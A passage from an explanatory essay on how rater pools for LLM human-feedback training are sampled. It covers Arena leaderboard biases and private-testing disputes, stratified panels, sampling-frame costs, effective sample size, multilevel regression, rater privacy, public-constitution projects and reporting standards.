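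The same ambiguity affects comparisons between languages. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) ranked 52 models using about 89,000 Arena votes. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average when the researchers counted only votes from one language family. Grok-4, one of those five, came last in the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Speakers of these languages may have different tastes, but Grok-4 may also have written worse answers in them, which English-speaking voters would never have seen.

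Some of the movement is probably noise. The study included groups with as few as 50 votes, in which each of the 52 models would appear about twice. Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same two models. A 64–36 split between two models is enough to produce that figure, and such a split can arise without deep disagreement between voters if each model is better on different prompts.

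*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average across Arena, did noticeably worse with some of the four language groups examined. The paper proposes instead drawing at random from several models, with probabilities chosen to make the win rate in the worst-served group as high as possible. For Arena, this produced a mix of four models.

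A separate arena can bring in more people who speak a particular language. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) draws on about 137,000 decisive French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. In Arena's early data, fewer than 5,000 conversations were in French, less than 2% of the total.

### Voters who become harder to please

Volunteers' standards can change even when the pool is fixed. Chen and colleagues tested this by tracking votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

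The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The increase in harshness remained after the researchers controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts. The records contained no prompt text, however, so the researchers may have missed subtler changes in the prompts. Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

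A thumbs-down is closer to an Arena vote of "both are bad" than to a choice between answers, because users judge a single answer against their own standard. If ChatGPT users changed in the same way as Arena voters, an unchanged model would collect more thumbs-down every month, and a developer might conclude that the model had got worse. Comparing it with another unchanged model over the same months would reveal the change in users.

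### The dispute over private testing

A high Arena rank is valuable publicity, so companies have good reason to train their models to please its voters. LMArena has told voters that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arena gave a few companies a much better chance to train for its voters than others had. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and companies could choose which version's score to make public. The paper also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a rival developer that had submitted its own models.

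Arena replied that any company could test several versions, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It also objected that open models made up 40.9% of its official statistics, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' figure is close to Arena's if it includes models whose weights alone are public. They attribute 29.7% of the data to these models and 8.9% to fully open-source models, for a total of 38.6%.

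The more important disagreement is about how much a company gains by testing many versions and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulations, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena says the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes come in.

Part of any gain is luck. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, but four other models ranked between the two copies, so luck alone could have changed a published rank. New votes would gradually remove this error.

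They would not remove a real difference between versions. Arena considers it a benefit that companies can find their best model this way, but the votes show only which version Arena's voters like best. A company that uses these votes to choose among 27 versions builds those voters' tastes into a product that other people will use.

The blogger Simon Willison criticized Arena's first response for ignoring the incentive to game the ranking and for hiding how a company's other versions had performed. In its longer reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

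Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment therefore can't show how much the model would have gained with real voters, but it suggests that a developer can improve on Arena-style prompts without improving much elsewhere.

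### Rankings from a stratified sample

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking that Prolific built partly because Arena's voters are self-selected. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, with quotas for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then compared the models. They weighted the results to match census data.

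Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among 28 models, as it did in the analyses of Arena votes from 2025, and Grok-4 ranked near the top in both. The comparison is rough because the lists of models differed, but self-selection doesn't seem to have put an unpopular model at the top of Arena.

Below the top, the order depended on who was judging. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A volunteer site that attracts mostly young people could therefore rank this model too high.

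Many models had similar scores, so chance could account for some of these shifts. But chance should affect the ethnic and political groupings at least as much, because they divide the sample more finely. The larger figure for age therefore probably reflects a real difference. That difference may be in what older people asked about rather than in their taste, because HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, as Arena's voters do. All of HUMAINE's participants had also signed up for paid online studies, and census weights can't correct for that.

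Prolific's later update, with 51 models, reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. Yet DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, and the reverse was true of Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models. As in the annotation studies, differences too small to predict one person's judgements can still shift a group's average. The 1% figure also seems to be based on the length of people's comments, not on which model they chose.

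### Are users the right people to ask?

The best defence of volunteer feedback is that a product should please the people who use it. Users bring real problems and are affected by the answers they get, while a paid rater may not care whether an answer to somebody else's question is useful. An adult who has never used a chatbot has no experience of its answers. For a decision such as how long ChatGPT's answers should be, its users are therefore a more sensible target population than all adults.

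But even if users are the target population, those who leave feedback may not represent them. Gallup reported in November 2026 that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. If the daily users work with AI on 20 days a month and the remaining 37% on two, the daily users account for 81% of the days of use. If everyone is also equally likely to leave feedback on any day they use AI, most of the feedback will come from fewer than a third of the users.

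The user population is also changing, and it differs between products. In a poll reported in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, about 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. Feedback from a product's current users can't show what would attract people who don't use it, and it leaves out those who tried the product, disliked its answers and left. If a company trains its model to please those who stayed, the next group of users may resemble them even more.

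The defence is weakest where answers affect people who never see them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctors can click thumbs-up for notes that save them time, but their patients can't rate the notes, even though an error could harm them.

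## Designing a sampling frame for human feedback

Suppose a company has a budget for 40,000 ratings and wants to learn how blunt its chatbot should be with people in the United States. It has to decide whom the ratings should represent, where to find those people, how much work to give each of them and what to record. The early decisions limit the later ones, because weighting can't supply the views of people the company had no way to ask.

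### Naming the population and the task

The target population needs a definition specific enough to sample from, such as "adults in the United States who used the chatbot in the past month" rather than "our users". The company can then work out which list to start with, and outsiders can check who is missing. The definition should also state what role the ratings play, since applying the designers' judgement more widely requires different raters from representing the public.

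Some developers will object that many rating tasks have right answers, and so need knowledgeable raters more than representative ones. Eckman and colleagues agree in their 2026 course that expertise matters more for niche tasks, but it is hard to know which tasks those are. Chew and colleagues offer a test of whether a set of ratings fits better with one true label per item or with a truth that varies from rater to rater. A company could run it on a small pilot in which the same people rate the same items.

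Many prompts raise both kinds of question. Doctors can judge whether the five-day fasting plan is dangerous, but they have no special authority on whether a refusal would be patronizing. The company can put those two questions to separate pools instead of asking one pool whether the answer is "good".

### Five frames and whom they miss

**An address-based panel** comes closest to covering everyone. The survey organization draws homes at random from the US Postal Service's address list, invites people by mail to join a standing panel, and surveys them online. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* notes that the chance of drawing each address is known, but the chance that someone will join is not. The people who join are unusually civic-minded. All three address-based panels in Pew's test overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by eight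 or nine points, even after weighting for volunteering and voter registration. The three opt-in samples were within about three points.

Language can also exclude people. The American Life Panel, which the research institute RAND recruits mainly by probability methods, includes only people who speak English or Spanish, according to ICPSR's *American Life Panel (ALP)*. RAND supplies computers and internet access to members who lack them.

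RAND charges $19,500 for a five-minute survey of 1,000 adults. If rating one comparison takes a minute, each rating costs $3.90, and 40,000 ratings would take eight such surveys and cost $156,000. The same survey costs more for narrower groups, at $23,875 for parents of school-age children and $52,000 for young people.

**An online quota panel** is far cheaper. Petrova and colleagues paid raters £9 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 people working for 40 minutes each would cost £6,000 before the platform's fees. The frame misses everyone who hasn't signed up, which in some countries is nearly everyone. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, wanted people in five countries to judge their models, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The frame also admits people who click without reading. In the opt-in samples Pew tested, 19% of Hispanic adults answered "yes"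 to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the address-based panels.

**A sortition pool** is drawn from another sampling frame by a lottery with quotas, so it misses anyone that frame misses. Its main drawback is that it excludes many available raters. The lottery in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* left about nine in ten raters unused. Its quotas also did not account for people who had answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", so they were not guaranteed a fair share of places.

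**Product users** are easy for a company to reach because it already has their accounts. It can invite a random sample of them instead of relying on people who choose to press a feedback button. This frame misses non-users, including people who gave up on the product and people its answers affect indirectly. The list costs almost nothing, so most of the budget can go to paying participants and reminding those who don't reply. Accounts don't match people one to one, since a person may have several and a family may share one.

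**A professional register or panel** suits questions that need expertise. RAND maintains panels of 30,000 school teachers and 7,000 principals. RAND's *Omnibus Surveys FAQ* lists the same price, $2,000 per simple question, for teachers and the general public, so surveying professionals need not cost more once a panel exists. The frame excludes pupils, patients and clients, but a random sample from it can show how divided a profession is. The earlier study had too few psychiatrists, only three, to show this.

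The company could combine frames. It could collect most of its ratings from an online panel and spend $19,500 on having 1,000 people from a probability panel judge five pairs each, which would give 100 ratings on each of 50 pairs. The margin of error on any one pair would be about ten points, but comparing the two panels across all 50 pairs would show whether the online panel leaned towards, for example, longer or blunter answers.

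### Choosing strata

Strata are the groups a company recruits separately so that each has enough members. If the only aim is to estimate the population's average, each group's share of the rater pool should roughly match its share of the population. But a group making up 5% of adults would then have only 50 of 1,000 places, and the margin of error for its preferences would be 14 points.

Small groups have even fewer votes per comparison when the ratings cover many models. Khalaf and colleagues analyzed HUMAINE votes on 15 models. The largest ethnic group had supplied 14,266 votes, and the smallest had supplied 1,392, an average of about 13 for each possible pair of models.

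Recruiting extra members of small groups makes estimates for the whole pool only slightly less precise. If the company gave the 5% group 200 of the 1,000 places, then weighted their answers back down to 5%, the margin of error for that group would halve to seven points. By Kish's formula, the whole pool would be as precise as 877 equally weighted people. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), like *DICES*, went as far as making the groups equal in size. It recruited raters evenly across combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge about 1,000 pairs of prompts and images.

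Critics say demographic quotas are poor proxies for values, and the annotation studies largely support this. That is a reason to add better strata rather than abandon stratification. A company could ask its raters some questions from an established values survey and compare their answers with those of a national random sample. If its raters were much less religious than the public, it could recruit more religious people or give more weight to the feedback of those it already had. It still wouldn't know how well its raters represented the public on traits the survey didn't cover.

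### Recruiting people and keeping them

Survey panels that need the same people for years pay them reasonably and ask for little of their time. The Understanding America Study, run by the University of Southern California, pays $20 for a 30-minute survey and sends about one survey a month. ICPSR reports that 70% to 80% of American Life Panel members typically complete a given survey, and that few leave the panel. A rating project that offers long shifts at low pay will keep the people who need the money or enjoy the work, even if the pool started out balanced.

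Experienced raters may stop judging answers as newcomers would. Pew now surveys only part of its panel at a time and has begun to retire members from over-represented groups. A rating project could do both, and could also cap the number of ratings from each person so that a few enthusiasts don't dominate the data.

Quality checks should detect careless work without penalizing unusual opinions. Petrova and colleagues used an AI model to detect one-word or copied messages and warn the participant, and they removed anyone who received three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample. Eckman and colleagues describe evidence from surveys that a prompt to slow down made hasty respondents take longer without causing them to quit. They also suggest test items such as "Choose yellow below", which catch inattentive people whatever their values. Checking whether raters agree with the company's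 own staff can also penalize attentive people whose values differ.

### Many ratings from few people

The company could get its 40,000 ratings from 40 people who give 1,000 each, or from 1,000 people who give 40 each. The second option gives much more information, because ratings from the same person partly repeat each other.

To see how much more, give each rating a variance of 1 and suppose that 10% of it is stable within a rater. The stable part could be a taste for blunt answers, which will show up whenever a blunt answer meets a gentle one. Averaging $m$ ratings from one person shrinks the other 90% of the variance and leaves the stable 10% alone, so the person's average has a variance of $0.1 + 0.9/m$. Averaging over $k$ people divides this by $k$. The number of independent ratings that would be equally precise is

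$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the stable share. For 40 people giving 1,000 each, the formula gives 40,000/100.9, or about 400. For 1,000 people giving 40 each, it gives 40,000/4.9, or about 8,200.

| Raters | Ratings each | Worth if 2% is stable | Worth if 10% is stable | Worth if 30% is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 22,500 | 8,200 | 3,100 |
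| 10,000 | 4 | 37,700 | 30,800 | 21,100 |

If stable differences between raters account for 10% of the variance in ratings, 40 people can't provide more precision than 400 independent ratings, however many ratings they each give. If the same share applied to Anthropic's 2022 data, in which about 20 people produced 80% of the comparisons, the 162,000 published comparisons would be as precise as at most about 310 independent ones. These figures account for random error but not selection bias.

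More people also cost more to find and train. If each new rater costs $70 and each rating 50 cents, the pool of 40 costs $22,800 and the pool of 1,000 costs $90,000. The most efficient number of ratings per person is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost per rater}}{\text{cost per rating}} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} = \sqrt{140 \times 9} \approx 35$$

For the price of the 40-person pool, the company could hire 260 people to give 35 ratings each. It would collect 9,100 ratings instead of 40,000, but they would carry as much information as about 2,070 independent ratings, five times the equivalent figure for the 40-person pool.

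The thousandth rating from the same person adds almost nothing to an estimate of what a population prefers. Collecting many ratings per person makes sense when a developer wants to learn individual tastes, which requires a long record for each rater, or when the guidelines are complicated and take time to master.

### How many raters each item needs

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more raters per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once produced more consistent system rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), however, concludes that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible.

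How many people should rate each item depends on the purpose of the study. If a developer wants to know which system is better on average, a rating of a new document helps more than a second rating of the same document, because it also reduces the error from the choice of test documents. Measuring how people divide over a particular answer requires many people to judge that answer. If the public splits 60 to 40, the majority of three randomly chosen raters will disagree with the public's majority 35% of the time, and the majority of 25 will still disagree with it 15% of the time.

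Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that ignoring the fact that the same people rate many items can make a difference between models look more statistically significant than it is. They used real ratings to simulate two models, one that answered as the human raters did and a worse one with some answers randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings from DICES, the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored the overlap in raters between items and 0.045 when it included it. In a dataset of social media comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the overlap raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

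They recommend more raters per item, especially for measures that compare the whole spread of opinion. For some of these measures, the smallest sufficient budget in DICES was 1,000 ratings with 100 raters per item, which leaves only ten items. Ten were enough because the simulation spread the worse model's errors at random. A real model may fail only on medical questions or only in long conversations, and ten items could easily miss those failures.

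In a mixed design, each of the 1,000 raters could judge ten pairs from a shared set of 100, plus 30 pairs that nobody else sees. 100 people would then judge each shared pair, which would show where people disagree, and the other 30,000 pairs would still give the reward model variety.

### Estimating the views of groups with few raters

Even in this design, most pairs have one rater, and many have none from a given group. Multilevel regression with post-stratification can make better use of such thin data. A statistical model estimates how likely each type of person is to choose answer A, borrowing information from similar people and similar items, and the researcher averages the estimates by population share:

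$$\hat{P}(A) = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,\hat{p}_c$$

Here $\hat{p}_c$ is the estimate for one type of person, such as women over 65 with a degree, and $N_c/N$ is that type's population share.

The borrowing works by partial pooling. Suppose 12 of 20 younger raters choose the blunt answer but only one of four raters over 65 does, and people over 65 make up 20% of adults. Simple weighting gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25%, or 53%, which leans heavily on four people. Now suppose that on other pairs the two age groups usually differ by about ten points, in either direction. A gap of 35 points is then probably mostly luck. Treating the younger figure as exact for simplicity, the model gives the older raters' own data a weight of

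$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.24/4} \approx 0.14$$

where 0.24 is the variance of a single yes-or-no choice. The estimate for older people moves only 14% of the way from 60% towards 25%, to 55%, and the estimate for the population becomes 59%. With 100 older raters and the same 25%, the weight would rise to 0.81 and the estimate for older people would fall to 32%. The model listens to a group more as it hears more from it.

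This method suits ratings well. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) points out that ordinary regression assumes independent data, whereas each rating depends on both a rater and an item, and that two traits can have a combined effect that neither explains alone. HUMAINE's model estimates an overall strength for each chatbot, then adds adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. This helps separate the effects of these traits when a person belongs to several groups. But because the adjustments are added together, the model can't represent a preference found only among, say, young Hispanic Republicans.

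Partial pooling can hide disagreement from minorities. If older people really do dislike this one answer, four raters will be too few to move the model's estimate for them far from everyone else's. The method also relies on the central assumption of weighting, that raters of a given type resemble the people of that type who never signed up.

### Recording traits without exposing people

None of this works unless the company records who gave each rating, which threatens the raters' privacy. It can also damage the data, because some crowdworkers give false answers to protect themselves, and those answers are used directly in the weights.

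A few broad traits can identify a rater. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education and five ethnic groups make 120 combinations. Adding the 50 states makes 6,000, so many raters in a pool of 1,000 would have a combination that no one else shares. The data would also link those raters to their political and religious judgements.

The company can reduce the risk by asking only for traits it plans to use, in broad bands, and by storing them apart from names and payment details. It may not need to ask at all, because a panel may already hold much of this information. RAND's *American Parents Panel Pricing* explains that clients can select members by demographics or by earlier survey answers. For public release, the company could publish the broad bands and let researchers apply to see finer ones. It has to keep the anonymous code that links each person's ratings, because nobody could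 calculate how many independent ratings the data are equivalent to without it.

### Asking for rules instead of ratings

Some projects have tried to include public preferences without recruiting people for thousands of comparisons. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write and vote on principles for an Anthropic model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey the company used to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. PLURAL starts from a survey that people had already answered and recruits no new raters for its training data.

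| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries |
| What they did | Proposed principles and voted on them | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Answered questions about their values |
| What this measures | Support for general rules | Preferences in selected hard cases | Views on how people ought to live |
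| Who turned it into training data or policy | Researchers | Researchers, an AI model and internal reviewers | AI models |

Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the public on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, because their survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. They thought this would do little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But going by that figure, the screen could have excluded up to two fifths of adults.

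Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers gave them 21 example statements to start with, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. They removed duplicate, offensive, unclear or irrelevant statements, which left 275. To choose among these, they sorted voters into two groups by how they had voted, multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement, and kept the statements that scored at least about 0.72.

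This rule partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to majority rule. The groups had 708 and 386 members. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one backed a statement, it would have 88% support overall but score only 0.69 and fail. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass. But the rule protects a minority only if it is large enough to form its own group. If a 5% minority, all in the larger group, rejected a statement that every other voter backed, the statement would still score 0.92.

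The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's list had 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also trained the public model and the comparison model on the same human feedback about helpfulness, so the new process supplemented an ordinary rater pool.

The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more stress on objectivity and accessibility. The resulting model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. Its answers to opinion polls matched those of every political group slightly less well, by two to three points, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who ask for an impartial chatbot may get one that doesn't share their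 views, which is another reason not to use opinion polls to measure what people want from a model.

### What OpenAI asked, and what it kept for itself

OpenAI had consulted the public before. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise in which a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results, but not to be bound by them.

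For the 2025 survey, the company chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated contrasting answers, plus one from GPT-4o. Participants had to read English but could explain their rankings in their own language. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

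The 80% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much.

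Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with participants. It had reasons for keeping control, such as the risk of large-scale political manipulation, which nobody judging a single answer would consider. In Coyne's terms, though, the participants supplied evidence and had no authority.

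### Turning survey answers into preference pairs

PLURAL draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running surveys conducted face to face with nationally representative samples. This gives it a much better sampling frame than any crowd platform. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national sample on sex, age and education. They sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 groups about how people ought to behave.

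For each respondent and group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic profile and answers. It invented a realistic request for advice and two replies, one that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. A second prompt expanded the replies into the style of a chatbot. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs, but they come from only 82,000 sets of answers from 2,000 people, so the dataset contains less information about the public than its size suggests.

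The generated replies kept much of the information in the survey answers. A classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated replies. Training a small Llama model on one country's pairs brought it 16% to 28% closer to that country's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of national cultures that surveyed middle managers. In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's answer over the original model's 66% of the time.

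In that test, people judged which answer was more typical of their country's values, not which they would rather receive. The researchers also used the 36 prompts on which the two models differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker in ordinary use. The trained models showed only about 18% of the real variation between countries. A better sample couldn't have fixed this, because the variation was lost during training.

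PLURAL's main weakness is that no respondent saw a chatbot's answer. The language model had to predict, for example, what a person who values obedience in children would want to hear about a teenager's homework, and its predictions may reflect stereotypes. The data also include whatever respondents believed, such as that bribery can be justified or that men have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues leave developers to decide what to do with such views, so using the dataset doesn't reduce developers' discretion.

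### When a representative pool outvotes a minority

Suppose 5% of people need plain, literal answers and strongly prefer them, while most others like a more playful style. Most raters in a perfectly representative pool will choose the playful answer, and training may then make the model playful nearly all the time. Recruiting extra members of the minority would measure their preference more precisely, but weighting the ratings to match the population would return their share of the vote to 5%.

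Protecting minorities requires a different rule for combining ratings, or a model that adapts to the user. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse a group fares with the shared model than with one trained for that group. A company could set a limit on this regret before training. Someone would still have to decide which minorities count and how much the majority should give up for them, because the choice of sampling frame doesn't determine either.

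### What to report

Survey firms already have a model for disclosure. In 2014 the American Association for Public Opinion Research launched its Transparency Initiative, whose members agree to publish their question wording, recruitment methods and weighting. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that member firms' polls have been more accurate than others', though this may be because careful firms are more willing to join. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Technical Overview* (2025) is a detailed example of disclosure, covering the panel's sampling frames, response rates, follow-up of people who didn't reply, and efforts to include households without internet access.

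An equivalent standard for rater pools could require the following:

| What to report | What readers could check |
|---|---|
| Target population, and the role of the ratings | Whether the pool needed to be representative at all |
| Sampling frame, and any language or device requirements | Who had no chance of taking part |
| Numbers invited, accepted, screened out and lost, with the reasons | Where selection happened, and whether screening favored certain opinions |
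| Pay, and the number of ratings from each rater | How many independent ratings the data are worth |
| Instructions, with dates of any changes | Whether raters were answering the same question throughout |
| How the company chose prompts and candidate answers | Which preferences the data could not reveal |
| Raters' traits beside population figures | Which groups are missing or rare |
| Weights, and the rule for combining ratings | How much say each group had |
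| Individual ratings, linked by anonymous codes | Where people disagreed, and how the result would change under other weights |

Most of this takes little extra work, because a company needs the same records to pay its raters and train its models. Releasing individual ratings is harder, because it raises privacy concerns and companies regard the data as valuable. A company that won't release them could still publish the number of raters, the share of ratings that came from the busiest tenth of raters, and the results for each large group of raters.
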